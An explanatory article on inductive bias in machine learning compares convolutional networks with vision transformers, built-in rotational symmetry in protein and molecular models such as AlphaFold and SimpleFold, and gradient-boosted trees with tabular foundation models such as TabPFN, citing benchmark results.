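In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023) argue that many studies had compared new transformers with old convolutional networks trained with less computation. They pre-trained NFNets, a more recent convolutional design, on about 4 billion labelled images and fine-tuned them on ImageNet. The table compares their largest model with published results for transformers. Computation is in thousands of core-hours on one type of Google chip, and the transformer figures are estimates.

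| Model | Type | Computation | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 110 | 90.3% |
| ViT-g/14 | Transformer | 120 | 90.2% |
| SoViT-400m/14 | Transformer | 130 | 90.3% |
| ViT-G/14 | Transformer | 280 | 90.45% |

A further change to fine-tuning raised the NFNet's accuracy to 90.4%. The NFNet and transformer results came from separate experiments. The transformers had trained on an earlier, 3-billion-image version of the collection, and the NFNets were designed for this type of chip and run less efficiently on others. Still, the results are good evidence that convolution does not lower the maximum accuracy a network can reach on ImageNet, even with billions of training images.

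Smith and colleagues write that their work "reinforces the bitter lesson", because data and computation mattered more than the choice between two sensible designs. This finding is consistent with Sutton's view of the value of computation, but it counts against the stricter reading of his lesson, that built-in knowledge of space eventually holds a system back.

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* (2022) had reached a similar result with ConvNeXt, a modernised convolutional network. After pre-training on a large version of ImageNet, ConvNeXt matched or beat similarly sized versions of Swin, a transformer that restricts attention to local windows. Plain ViTs later matched ConvNeXt for comparable computation, which *ViT-5* (2026) credits to better training methods. Some of the difference that researchers had attributed to inductive bias therefore came from outdated designs and training methods.

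### Vision models in 2025 and 2026

Most large vision models now use transformers. *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's model of the same name, a vision transformer with almost 7 billion weights that learned from images without labels. According to *UltraBench 2* (2026), the model's training set contained 1.689 billion images from public Instagram posts. With its weights frozen, DINOv3 equalled the best earlier result on ADE20k, a test that requires a system to assign every pixel to a category.

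Siméoni and colleagues then trained smaller models to imitate the large one, including ConvNeXts for devices with limited computing power. Two of these models need about the same computation for a 512-by-512 image:

| Model | Weights | Billions of operations per image | ImageNet ReaL | ObjectNet | ADE20k |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S+ | 29 million | 79 | 88.0 | 54.6 | 48.8 |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 89 million | 81 | 89.2 | 61.3 | 46.3 |

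The convolutional network is better at naming objects in the first two tests, and the transformer is better at labelling pixels. But ConvNeXt-Base has three times as many weights as the transformer, and both models learned from the same large transformer, so the comparison is weak evidence about which design would learn better directly from images.

Models that handle both text and images usually pass each image through a separately pre-trained vision network, called an encoder, before a language model processes it. Some recent models simplify this arrangement. Kimi K3 trains its encoder from scratch together with the language model, and Google's Gemma has no encoder and feeds image patches directly to the language model. *Unbundling Multimodal Vision Encoding* (Brown, Hoang et al., 2026) compared these options by training every model from scratch on the same data with the same total computation.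 An encoder trained jointly with the language model did as well as a pre-trained one. Models without an encoder did worse on questions about images, even when the language model had as many extra weights as the encoder contained. But adding weights used only for images to the language model's early layers worked about as well as a separate encoder. The useful bias was weak, because it reserved some capacity for images without specifying what to compute.

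It is unclear whether this advantage disappears with scale. In *How Far Are We from Removing the Visual Encoder?*, Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026) found that models without an encoder lagged at every scale they tested but improved faster. They extrapolated that these models would catch up at about 6 × 10²¹ operations, though much later on captioning and reading text in images. Brown and colleagues tested up to 2.9 × 10²² operations, and the models without an encoder were still behind. The comparison is imperfect because Chen and colleagues measured prediction loss while Brown and colleagues measured correct answers, but the later result is still a reason to be cautious about the extrapolation.

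Some researchers still add convolution to such systems. *ConvCue* (2026), for example, supplements the encoder of a vision-language model with a pre-trained convolutional branch.

### When images are scarce

Convolution still has a clear advantage when a model must learn from a small dataset without pre-training. *A Case for Axis-Decoupled, Channel-Primary Vision Transformers without Auxiliary Modules* (2026) compares CvT-13, a transformer that includes convolution, with a plain ViT of similar size. On CIFAR-100, which has 50,000 training images in 100 classes, CvT-13 reached 83.4% accuracy and the plain ViT reached 74.0%. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes, CvT-13 reached 70.7% and the plain ViT reached 61.2%.

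The advantage also appears outside ordinary photographs. *Neural Networks for Predicting Permeability Tensors of 2D Porous Media* (2025) tested networks that use an image of a material's pores to estimate how easily fluid flows through the material. ConvNeXts were accurate even with small training sets. The two ViTs needed more data, and only one caught up when trained on all 16,000 examples.

Pre-training can remove this advantage if the new task is similar enough to the earlier data. Dosovitskiy and colleagues also tested their models on 19 tasks with only 1,000 training examples each. Their largest ViT, pre-trained on JFT-300M, averaged 77.6%, compared with 76.3% for a large ResNet pre-trained on the same images. Having few labelled examples is therefore a weaker reason to choose convolution than having few images of any kind.

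### How a transformer can learn locality

A transformer can acquire local attention by training on large amounts of data. Santiago Toledo and Martínez (2026), in *Inducing Spatial Locality in Vision Transformers through the Training Protocol*, cite Raghu and colleagues, who found local attention heads in the early layers of ViTs pre-trained on JFT-300M. Large ViTs trained only on ImageNet did not develop them, although a smaller one did to some degree.

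Santiago Toledo and Martínez investigated whether changes in training could have the same effect on small data sets. They used a ViT with 2.4 million weights that divides each image into an 8-by-8 grid of patches. For each head, they calculated

attention distance = average over patches i of Σⱼ aᵢⱼ dᵢⱼ / D

where aᵢⱼ is the share of patch i's attention that goes to patch j, dᵢⱼ is the distance between the two, and D is the diagonal of the grid, about 9.9 patches. A head that attends only to each patch itself scores 0.

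They tested three additions to a basic training procedure. CutMix pastes a rectangle from one image into another and mixes the labels in proportion to area, so a picture that is 70% cat and 30% dog gets a label with the same proportions. AutoAugment applies a collection of geometric and colour changes found by automated search, and label smoothing makes the target labels slightly less certain. The results on CIFAR-100 included:

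| Training | Accuracy | Lowest attention distance of any head |
|---|---|---|
| Basic | 48.5% | 0.316 |
| Basic + CutMix | 55.1% | 0.021 |
| Basic + AutoAugment | 55.2% | 0.254 |
| Basic + label smoothing | 49.2% | 0.315 |
| All three | 63.4% | 0.008 |
| All except CutMix | 55.6% | 0.210 |

In all eight combinations, the lowest distance was at most 0.024 with CutMix and at least 0.210 without it. The researchers attribute this to CutMix forcing the network to classify from parts of an image, which rewards it for extracting information from small regions. AutoAugment improved accuracy just as much without producing local heads, so that gain did not require locality.

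The most local head, however, keeps most of its attention on the patch itself, unlike a typical convolutional filter. Adjacent patches are 1/9.9, or about 0.1, apart on this scale, so a score of 0.008 means that on average at least 92% of the attention stays on that patch. A head that spread its attention evenly over a 3-by-3 block would score about 0.11. The effect was also much weaker on CIFAR-10, where the full set of additions lowered the minimum only from 0.317 to 0.199, and on Tiny-ImageNet, where the minimum fell only from 0.301 to 0.244. Santiago Toledo and Martínez ran each condition once, and tested the additions separately only on CIFAR-100. The experiment shows that augmentation can change where a small transformer attends, but even the best accuracy, 63.4%, was well below CvT-13's on the same data set.

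### The price of a missing bias

In the first ViT experiments, convolution lost its advantage somewhere between 9 million and 90 million training images. This range applies to ResNets and early ViTs, and is not a general measure of how much data can replace inductive bias. The researchers also added no extra regularisation (measures against overfitting) when they trained on the smaller subsets. Later training methods reduced the amount of data transformers need, partly by supplying knowledge about images through augmentation.

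None of these studies trained modern convolutional networks and transformers side by side, with the same data and equally careful tuning, on datasets ranging from thousands to billions of images. They mostly used natural photographs, which suit convolution. Training both designs on billions of images with shuffled pixels would show more directly whether a convolutional network can overcome a bias that is wrong for its data. Goldblum and colleagues' experiment with tables suggests that such a network could still learn something, but the experiment was small.

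For many kinds of image, nobody has enough data to replace built-in assumptions with learned ones. A post from Brown University (2026) mentions a general model for CT scans trained on 150,000 scans, far fewer than the 1.3 million photographs on which ResNets still beat ViTs when both are trained on them. It also suggests that models of three-dimensional data need fewer examples than models of flat images, but notes that researchers haven't yet measured the difference properly. If so, the number of training images at which a transformer overtakes a convolutional network could be quite different for scans than for photographs.

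## Built-in symmetry in models of proteins and molecules

Rotating an isolated molecule does not change its energy, and the forces on its atoms rotate with it. This symmetry is exact, whereas locality in photographs has exceptions. Engineers can build the symmetry into a network or let the network learn it from rotated examples. AlphaFold 2, which transformed protein structure prediction, had some of it built in, while its successor, AlphaFold 3, learns it from examples.

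### Equivariance under rotation

Let x stand for the positions of a molecule's atoms, f(x) for the forces on them and R for a rotation. The function f is equivariant under rotation if

f(Rx) = R f(x)

for every molecule and every rotation. In words, turning the molecule and then calculating the forces gives the same result as calculating the forces and then turning them.

Suppose an atom at (0, 0, 0) repels another at (1, 0, 0) with a force of (2, 0, 0). Rotating the molecule 90 degrees about the third axis moves any point (a, b, c) to (−b, a, c). The second atom moves to (0, 1, 0), and the force on it becomes (0, 2, 0). An ordinary network trained only on the original position could predict anything for the rotated molecule. An equivariant network that predicts the original force correctly must also predict the rotated one correctly, because every layer obeys the formula. Energy has no direction,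 so its matching rule is invariance, E(Rx) = E(x). The simplest way to guarantee invariance is to calculate the energy from the distances between atoms, which rotation doesn't change.

Equivariance is a hard bias, but it excludes only functions that are wrong in some orientation, because the laws of physics have no preferred direction. Assuming locality in photographs, by contrast, can also exclude correct functions.

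Rotational symmetry holds only if the input includes everything that singles out a direction. Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues (2024), in *Does equivariance matter at scale?*, modelled falling and colliding objects, for which the direction of gravity has to rotate with the scene. Reflection also needs care. Most amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, have two mirror-image forms, and living things make proteins almost entirely from one of them. A model of protein structure therefore has to distinguish mirror images, even though a molecule and its mirror image have the same energy.

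### What AlphaFold 2 had built in

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. In CASP14, a blind test held in 2020, its median error for the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom (about 1.4 ångströms). The next best method had a median error of 2.8 ångströms.

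Much of the built-in knowledge concerns evolution. Before making a prediction, the system searches databases for related proteins and lines up their sequences position by position. If changes at one position tend to accompany changes at another, the amino acids at those positions probably touch in the folded protein.

The network also keeps a table, called the pair representation, with an entry for every pair of amino acids. Distances in space have to be consistent. If A is 5 ångströms from B and B is 4 from C, then A and C are at most 9 apart. AlphaFold 2's "triangle updates" revise the entry for A and C using the entries for A and B and for B and C, which makes this rule easier to learn without enforcing it. In *The AlphaFold2 Method Paper* (2021), Mohammed AlQuraishi, a computational biologist who reviewed the paper, takes from this the general lesson that prior knowledge should shape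 how information flows through a network, not impose literal constraints on the answer.

Rotational symmetry is built in at the last stage, which gives each amino acid a position and orientation. In an operation called invariant point attention, each amino acid produces several points in its own coordinate system. The network places all the points in one shared space and uses the distances between them to calculate how much each amino acid draws on information from the others. Turning the whole protein leaves these distances, and therefore the attention, unchanged.

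Jumper and colleagues tested the design by removing components and retraining. AlQuraishi was most surprised that the model did almost as well without invariant point attention, as long as it kept "recycling", which feeds the network's output back through it up to three times. This result doesn't show that symmetry is useless, because other parts of the design also make orientation irrelevant. The sequences have no orientation, and the training loss compares the predicted and true structures only after aligning them.

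Evolutionary data had a clearer effect. Jumper and colleagues repeated the CASP14 predictions with fewer sequence databases and measured accuracy on a scale from 0 to 100. Accuracy fell by 0.4 points without one large database, 0.7 without another, and 6.1 without both. It hardly changed for most proteins but fell by more than 20 points for a few. Accuracy was also substantially lower for proteins with fewer than about 30 related sequences.

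AlphaFold 2's design as a whole can learn from relatively few structures. In *OpenFold*, Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the model and trained it on random samples of the training data. With 10,000 protein chains, 7.6% of the full set, it scored above 0.81 on a measure of local accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, compared with a peak of 0.83 for the full set. With 1,000 chains it reached 0.64. The first AlphaFold, trained on more than 100,000 chains, had a median of 0.62 in an earlier CASP, though on different proteins. The team also trained versions on proteins made almost entirely of one of the two most common local shapes, helices or sheets, and both kinds of version still scored above 0.7 on proteins that contain the two shapes together.

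These results are strong evidence that AlphaFold 2's inductive bias suits proteins, but they don't show how much of the benefit comes from rotational symmetry. The model also used more data than the number of structures suggests. Even the version trained on 1,000 chains received alignments drawn from databases of millions or billions of sequences.

### AlphaFold 3

AlphaFold 3 extends the method to complexes of proteins with DNA, RNA and small molecules. *Accurate structure prediction of biomolecular interactions with AlphaFold 3* (Abramson, Adler and colleagues, 2024) reports that simplifying the last stage of AlphaFold 2 had only a modest effect on accuracy. That stage also relied on coordinate systems that were designed for amino acids and are awkward to extend to arbitrary molecules.

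They replaced it with a diffusion module, a network that learns to remove noise. During training, the system randomly rotates and shifts a known structure and adds noise to the atoms' coordinates, and the module learns to recover the true positions. To predict a structure, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time. The module works on raw coordinates and has no built-in rotational symmetry.

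AlphaFold 3 kept much of the biological structure. It still uses alignments of related sequences, although only four blocks of the network process them, and the pair representation still passes through 48 blocks. Abramson and colleagues found AlphaFold 3 more accurate than an earlier version of AlphaFold built for protein complexes, on both complexes and single proteins. Too much changed between the two systems to attribute the improvement to any one decision, but a top structure predictor evidently doesn't need exact rotational symmetry.

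Giving up built-in geometry had a drawback. In a test on proteins with small molecules attached, 4.4% of AlphaFold 3's predictions violated chirality, meaning that part of a molecule had the wrong mirror-image form. This happened even though the model received correct reference structures as input and the procedure for choosing among its predictions penalised such errors. Rotational symmetry alone would not have prevented them, since a rotation never turns a chiral molecule into its mirror image.

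### SimpleFold

Wang, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleFold*, went further. Their model, developed at Apple, consists of standard transformer blocks and has no alignments, pair representation, triangle updates or equivariant layers. It learns a path from noise to structure. If x is the true set of positions and ε is random noise, a point on the path is

x_t = t x + (1 − t) ε

where t runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the true structure). The network receives x_t and the protein's sequence and learns to predict x − ε, the direction from the noise to the structure. Random rotations during training teach it the symmetry.

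The table gives average TM-scores for two sets of proteins, of which CASP14 is the harder. The TM-score measures how closely overall shapes match, and a score of 1 is a perfect match.

| Model | Alignments | Pair representation | CAMEO22 | CASP14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold 2 | Yes | Yes | 0.863 | 0.845 |
| ESMFold | No | Yes | 0.853 | 0.701 |
| SimpleFold, 3 billion weights | No | No | 0.837 | 0.720 |
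| SimpleFold, 100 million weights | No | No | 0.803 | 0.611 |

ESMFold is the most informative comparison for SimpleFold. Both replace alignments with a language model trained on protein sequences, but ESMFold keeps the pair representation. The larger SimpleFold model is slightly worse than ESMFold on the easier proteins and slightly better on the harder ones, so a pair representation no longer seems to give a clear advantage. Much of the larger gap between SimpleFold and AlphaFold 2 on CASP14 probably comes from AlphaFold 2's use of alignments. Some may also come from the training objective, since a version of AlphaFold 2 that Wang and colleagues describe as fine-tuned to generate structures from noise scored only 0.740.

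SimpleFold seems to support Sutton's Bitter Lesson only in part, because it learned partly from the predictions of specialised models. Its largest version trained on about 160,000 experimental structures and almost 9 million predicted by AlphaFold 2 and ESMFold. The predicted structures reflect the assumptions built into those models. SimpleFold shows that a general architecture can learn such knowledge from examples, but not that it could have reached the same accuracy from experimental structures alone. It also keeps some built-in assumptions of its own, including layers in which atoms attend only to nearby parts of the chain and a loss term based on the distances between atoms.

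### Whether the advantage lasts at scale

None of these protein models isolates the effect of symmetry. Brehmer and colleagues tried to isolate it by simulating 3 to 10 rigid objects that fall and collide. They compared an ordinary transformer with a network that followed the same design as closely as possible but was equivariant under rotations, reflections and shifts. Each network received the objects' positions at two moments and predicted them at a third. Both moved each object as a rigid whole, so even the ordinary transformer had some physics built in.

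They trained networks of many sizes with between 10¹⁶ and 10¹⁹ operations and fitted the test loss with the formula

loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

where N is the number of weights, D is the amount of training data, and the other four quantities are fitted separately for each architecture. Choosing the best N and D for a given number of operations C leads to

ordinary transformer: loss = 1.03 / C^0.268

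equivariant transformer: loss = 0.14 / C^0.236

With 10¹⁸ operations, the formulas give a loss of about 15 millionths for the ordinary transformer and 8 millionths for the equivariant one. The ordinary transformer needs 2^(1/0.268), or about 13, times as much computation to halve its loss. Its loss falls slightly faster than the equivariant transformer's, and if the fitted numbers are taken literally, the curves meet near 10²⁷ operations. That is a hundred million times the computation used in the largest experiment, and the difference between the exponents is within the margin of error, so the curves may never meet.

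The two architectures also differ in how additional computation is best divided between model size and data. According to the fit, the best use of a hundredfold increase in computation is about 4 times as many weights and 26 times as much data for the ordinary transformer, but 23 times as many weights and 4 times as much data for the equivariant one. One possible reason is that the equivariant network can represent free movement and gravity with very few weights, but needs many more to model collisions precisely.

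In a second experiment, Brehmer and colleagues fixed the computation at 10¹⁸ operations and varied the number of distinct examples. The ordinary transformer fell further behind the equivariant one as examples became scarce. Adding randomly rotated, reflected and shifted copies closed this gap when training passed over the data thousands of times. When there was enough data for the networks to see each example only once, the copies made no difference and the equivariant network was still ahead. Augmentation therefore made up for a shortage of examples but didn't remove the ordinary transformer's need for more computation. The experiments covered only one artificial task, and Brehmer and colleagues caution against extrapolating from it.

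### Forces on atoms

Chemists can calculate a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms from quantum mechanics, but this is slow, so they train networks to imitate the results. Many of these are graph networks, which connect atoms within a fixed distance of each other and pass information along the connections. In *Transformers Discover Molecular Structure Without Physical Priors*, Kreiman, Bai and colleagues (2025) instead used an almost unmodified language-model transformer, which takes the atoms' types and coordinates and the molecule's charge and spin as input. They trained it on 4 million randomly rotated structures from Open Molecules 2025, a large public collection. They compared it with eSEN, an equivariant graph network that they describe as state of the art, using the same training data and similar computation. They measured both models' errors on molecules with compositions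 that were not in the training data.

| | Transformer | eSEN |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1 billion | 6 million |
| Energy error (meV) | 118 | 130 |
| Force error (meV per ångström) | 18.4 | 13.0 |
| Time for 100 atoms (milliseconds) | 17.2 | 26.3 |

The transformer's energy error was 9% lower than eSEN's, but its force error was 41% higher. Built-in symmetry may help most with quantities that have a direction, such as force, although the two models also differ in other ways. The transformer ran faster despite its size because current chips and software suit its operations.

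Kreiman and colleagues also examined what the transformer had learned. They rotated molecules, predicted the forces and compared them with the rotated predictions for the unrotated molecules. The average cosine similarity was above 0.99, where 1 means the same direction and 0.99 corresponds to an angle of about 8 degrees. In the early layers, attention between two atoms fell roughly with the square of their distance and dropped off at around 6 to 12 ångströms, close to the cutoffs that engineers choose for graph networks. In later layers, attention extended further for isolated atoms than for tightly packed ones, whereas a fixed cutoff is the same for every atom.

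To check whether attention follows the underlying physics, they made up energies that depended on distance as 1/r, 1/r² or 1/r⁴ and trained small transformers on each. Attention fell more steeply with distance when the true law was steeper, and the learned exponent moved closer to the true one with more data and larger models. However, the main model gave almost no attention to spin, probably because high-spin molecules were rare in its training data. Developers can make any number of rotated copies of existing examples, but they need new calculations to add chemistry that the data lack.

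### Why simulations need energy conservation

A molecular simulation repeatedly calculates the forces on the atoms and moves them forward by a short time step. With steps of 0.5 femtoseconds, simulating 100 picoseconds takes 200,000 steps. The total energy of an isolated molecule should stay constant throughout. A network can guarantee this, apart from small errors due to the step size, by predicting only the potential energy E and calculating the forces as its negative gradient, F = −∇E, which points in the direction where E falls fastest. The atoms then gain no net energy from these forces when they return to their starting positions.

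Many networks predict the forces directly because it is faster, but then nothing guarantees that energy is conserved. For example, if the force on an atom at position (a, b) in a plane is (−b, a), it obeys the equivariance formula for every rotation in the plane. But it always pushes the atom around the centre in the same direction, so one lap of a circle of radius 1 adds 2π, or about 6.3, units of energy. In a simulation the atom would keep speeding up. A network can therefore have rotational symmetry without conserving energy. The version of eSEN in the table also predicts forces directly.

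Kreiman and colleagues ran 100-picosecond simulations to see how much this matters. In ten simulations with a heat bath, which adds and removes energy to hold the temperature steady, the transformer matched the distances between atoms from a larger reference model more closely than either of two versions of eSEN did. They then simulated five molecules without a heat bath. With a model that predicted forces directly, the energy drifted significantly. After fine-tuning to calculate forces from the energy, the transformer conserved energy accurately, though this made training less stable.

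### When exact symmetry pays

The usual argument for built-in symmetry is that data sets are small. When Ahdritz and colleagues wrote, the public archive of experimental structures held only 1,664 RNA structures, against about 132,000 distinct protein structures. Training on rotated copies can help in such fields, but it takes many passes over the data. Making the network deeper is a less promising substitute. *Improving Molecular Modeling with Geometric GNNs* (2024) tested graph networks on predicting the energies of catalysts. Some networks first rotated each structure to an orientation derived from its shape, while others had no help with symmetry. Even with up to 26 layers, the networks without help learned the symmetry less well and were less accurate, although larger data sets might change this.

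When data are plentiful, the choice depends on how efficiently each design uses real hardware. Brehmer and colleagues' equivariant network had roughly a thirteenfold advantage in counted operations. But they report that training times could differ up to tenfold between two models with the same operation count, and their equivariant code used the chips less efficiently. Until someone writes faster code, most of the advantage could therefore be lost in practice.

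Exact symmetry constraints matter more in simulation than in structure prediction. A biologist looking at a predicted protein doesn't care which way it faces, and a slight dependence on orientation rarely matters. In a simulation of 200,000 steps, however, the error in each step affects the next.

Developers can add symmetry after training. In frame averaging, they run the model on several orientations of a molecule, rotate each output back and average the results. With suitable orientations, the average is exactly equivariant. Running four orientations one after another would raise the transformer's time for 100 atoms from 17 to about 69 milliseconds, compared with 26 for eSEN.

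## Decision trees and neural networks on tables of data

Decision trees outperformed neural networks on tables, such as bank records and hospital charts, for years after neural networks had become the standard method for image and language tasks. Transformers trained on artificial tables have since outperformed decision trees on most small and medium-sized datasets. These transformers get much of their inductive bias from the artificial tables.

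### How boosted trees work

A decision tree predicts by testing one column at a time. A bank's tree might test whether an applicant is over 35 and, if so, whether their income exceeds 40,000 euros. These tests sort the training rows into groups, and the tree predicts a new applicant's outcome by averaging the outcomes in the group they fall into.

Gradient boosting adds up many small trees, fitting each one to the errors that the earlier trees left. Suppose four customers aged 20, 30, 40 and 50 spend 10, 10, 30 and 34 euros. The procedure first predicts the average, 21, for everyone, so the errors are −11, −11, 9 and 13. The first tree splits at age 35 because that reduces the squared errors most. It subtracts 11 for the two younger customers and adds 11 for the two older ones, so the predictions become 10, 10, 32 and 32. The remaining errors are 0, 0, −2 and 2, and the next tree splits at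 45 to reduce them. Popular implementations such as XGBoost, LightGBM and CatBoost usually apply only a fraction of each correction and combine hundreds of trees.

Because each test in a decision tree uses a single column, the boundaries between groups run parallel to the axes. The prediction is constant within a group and jumps at its boundary. This bias suits rules with a threshold in one column, such as "pensions start at 65", which a tree can represent with one split. It works less well for "income is more than three times the rent", because the tree has to approximate a sloping boundary with a series of steps.

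### Why trees led in 2022

In *Why do tree-based models still outperform deep learning on tabular data?* (2022), Grinsztajn, Oyallon and Varoquaux compared three tree methods with four neural networks, two of them transformers, on 45 datasets. They limited the main training sets to 10,000 rows and removed missing values. For each method and dataset, they tried about 400 combinations of settings. Trees were ahead however many of these combinations they allowed each method, and the gap was still wide after a long search. They plot the margin as curves of relative accuracy and give no overall figure. Leaving out categorical columns, such as occupation, narrowed the gap, but most of it remained.

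They then altered the tables to find out which biases mattered. In one experiment, they smoothed out abrupt changes in the training labels by averaging each label with those of similar rows, and left the test data unchanged. Even slight smoothing made the trees much less accurate but hardly affected the neural networks. The trees had evidently been learning irregular patterns that the networks missed. This is consistent with other researchers' findings that networks with ReLU have a bias toward smooth functions.

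A second set of experiments tested the effect of uninformative columns. Removing the less important half of the columns barely affected boosted trees, and trees trained only on the removed columns predicted poorly, so many of those columns contained little information. Removing them narrowed the performance gap between the trees and a ResNet adapted to tables (fully connected layers with residual connections), while adding columns of random numbers widened the gap.

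Finally, Grinsztajn and colleagues randomly rotated the data, replacing each column with a mixture of the original columns. This reversed the ranking of the methods, so the networks beat the trees. Only the ResNet was unaffected. One of the transformers, which processes each column separately before combining them, lost accuracy, but it had been less affected by uninformative columns. These experiments covered only numerical columns and yes-or-no targets, but they are good evidence that the trees' advantage depended on the original columns.

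### Rotation and irrelevant columns

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, had already proved that the two weaknesses are related. Ng (2004), in *Feature selection, L1 vs. L2 regularization, and rotational invariance*, calls a learner rotationally invariant if rotating all the training and test inputs in the same way leaves its predictions unchanged:

L[S](x) = L[MS](Mx)

Here L[S](x) is the prediction for input x after training on the data S, and M is any rotation. Ordinary neural networks have this property if their random starting weights are equally likely to point in any direction, but trees that split on one column at a time do not.

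Now suppose a table has n columns, and the label is 1 whenever the first column is above some threshold. Ng proved that for any rotationally invariant learner there is a problem of this kind on which the number of examples it needs is at least proportional to

n / ε

where ε is the error rate it must reliably reach. A good method for selecting columns needs only a number proportional to log n. Going from 10 columns to 1,000 therefore multiplies the first requirement by 100 and the second by 3.

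The difference arises because a rotationally invariant learner does not favour the first column over any mixture of columns. It has to find the right direction in n-dimensional space, which takes n − 1 angles to specify. A learner that considers only single columns has n options, so with 1,000 columns, specifying the right one takes about 10 bits.

Ng also tested two versions of logistic regression, a simple classifier that multiplies each column by a weight and adds up the results. One version penalised the sum of the squared weights, which rotation leaves unchanged. The other penalised the sum of their absolute values, which depends on the axes. For example, weights of 1 and 0 have a sum of 1, but rotating them by 45 degrees makes each about 0.71 and raises the sum to about 1.41. With 100 training examples and one relevant column, the first version's error rapidly approached 50% as Ng added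 irrelevant columns, while the second's remained very low even with 1,000 columns.

Ng's theorem concerns the worst case, so it does not show that real tables are this hard for neural networks, but experiments by Grinsztajn and colleagues suggest that the problem matters in practice.

### Why age and income should not be rotated

Age and income are different kinds of quantity, each with its own meaning, whereas a molecule's three coordinates are all distances along arbitrarily chosen axes. For someone aged 40 with an income of 30,000 euros, a table that records income in thousands contains the pair (40, 30), and rotating it by 45 degrees gives 7.1 and 49.5. If the table records income in single euros, the same rotation gives about −21,185 and 21,241, and age has almost no influence on either number. The rotated values depend on the unit of income and have no natural interpretation in either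 case.

Rotation also hides simple rules. A pension age of 65 is a threshold on one column, but after rotation it becomes a sloping boundary across two columns. Rotational symmetry, which helps models of molecules, is therefore a poor assumption for most tables.

### How TabPFN learns from artificial tables

*Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* (Hollmann, Müller and colleagues, 2025) describes TabPFN, a transformer that predicts missing labels in a table that was not in its training data. Developers train a foundation model once on broad data and then use it for many tasks. TabPFN's training data are millions of artificial tables.

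To make a table, a program generates a random causal model. This is a set of quantities connected by arrows, in which each quantity is a randomly chosen function of those that point to it, plus noise. For example, A might be a random number, B might jump from 0 to 1 when A passes 0.3, and C might be 2A − B. Some quantities become columns and another becomes the target, so the columns might be A and B, and the target might be whether C is positive. The program produces many rows from this model and then generates a new model for the next table.

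The transformer receives some rows with their labels and other rows without them. It predicts the missing labels, and the optimiser adjusts its weights to reduce the log loss. To keep the loss low over millions of tables, the transformer must learn to infer a rule from labelled rows. After training, a user supplies a real table with some rows labelled, and the transformer predicts the other labels by in-context learning.

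Neuralk-AI, which makes a similar model, explains in *Seldon TFM family* (2026) that such a network approximates a weighted average over all the processes that could have generated the table. Processes that fit the labelled rows better get more weight, as programs do in Solomonoff induction's mixture. Training on log loss pushes the network's predictions towards this average.

### Bias supplied through the data

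Developers choose the prior over these processes by writing the program that generates the tables. In *Seldon TFM family*, the random functions include linear, smooth and piecewise-constant ones. The program discards tables whose target cannot be predicted from the columns, and it removes cells from half of the tables to prepare the model for missing data. TabICL, another foundation model for tables, adds functions made of decision trees, so its network trains on examples of the abrupt, single-column rules that suit boosted trees.

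Developers can therefore change what the model learns without redesigning the network. *Mitra-v2* (Kong, 2026) credits a wider mix of artificial data for the ability of Amazon's model of the same name to adapt to new tables. *TabPFN-3.5* (Jäger, Erickson and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change in a recent successor of TabPFN. Its developers generated more tables with many columns, more with many categories in a column, and more in which the test rows came from a different group than the training rows. The new model did better than its predecessor on real tables of all these kinds. The developers also changed how the network encodes numbers and doubled its width, so the comparison does not show how much the artificial data contributed.

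The architecture is still a transformer, with no built-in splits or thresholds, but it does make some assumptions about tables. According to *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026), the first TabPFN treated each row as one element, while the 2025 version treats each cell as an element and alternates attention between rows and columns. This preserves the identity of the columns, which rotating the data would destroy. TabPFN-3.5 also encodes each number's rank within its column, so that a few extreme incomes do not squeeze the rest into a narrow range. Its final prediction combines eight passes over rearranged copies of the table.

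### Size and speed

Hollmann and colleagues reported that TabPFN took 2.8 seconds to outperform a combination of the strongest earlier methods that had been tuned for four hours, about 5,000 times as long. The comparison was for classification. Later versions accept much larger tables:

| Version | Year | Rows | Columns | Weights (classification) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First TabPFN | 2023 | 1,000 | 100 | 26 million |
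| TabPFN v2 | 2025 | 10,000 | 500 | 7 million |
| TabPFN-2.5 | 2025 | 100,000 | 2,000 | 11 million |
| TabPFN-3 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 53 million |
| TabPFN-3.5 | 2026 | 1,000,000 | 6,000 | 220 million |

Long tables still take a lot of computation. Above about 128,000 training rows, TabPFN-3.5's running time grows with the square of the number of rows, so doubling the rows quadruples the time. Users who need many predictions from the same table can store the results of processing its labelled rows and reuse them.

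### Standings on TabArena

*TabArena* (Erickson, Purucker and colleagues, 2025) is a continually updated benchmark of 51 real datasets selected from 1,053. In its first results, the best neural networks trained separately on each table matched or beat boosted trees, as did foundation models on small datasets. So the advantage trees had in 2022 had largely disappeared, even without pre-training.

TabArena uses Elo ratings. On the usual scale, a model 400 points ahead wins about ten of every eleven comparisons. Jäger and colleagues reported these results in September 2026. Times are in seconds per 1,000 rows, and "tuned" means that the developers searched for good settings and combined several models.

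| Model | Type | Elo | Fitting | Predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN-3.5 | Foundation model | 1866 | 1.83 | 0.44 |
| TabFM | Foundation model | 1780 | 17.11 | 7.00 |
| TabPFN-3.5-Fast | Foundation model | 1780 | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| RealMLP, tuned | Neural network | 1474 | 2,950.72 | 11.97 |
| LightGBM, tuned | Trees | 1404 | 417.05 | 2.64 |
| CatBoost, tuned | Trees | 1394 | 1,346.21 | 0.34 |
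| CatBoost, default | Trees | 1355 | 5.88 | 0.02 |

Switching from tuned LightGBM to the best method for each dataset would reduce the error by 16.4% on average, while switching from TabPFN-3.5 would reduce it by 7.0%. The difference is useful but much smaller than one might expect from the ratings.

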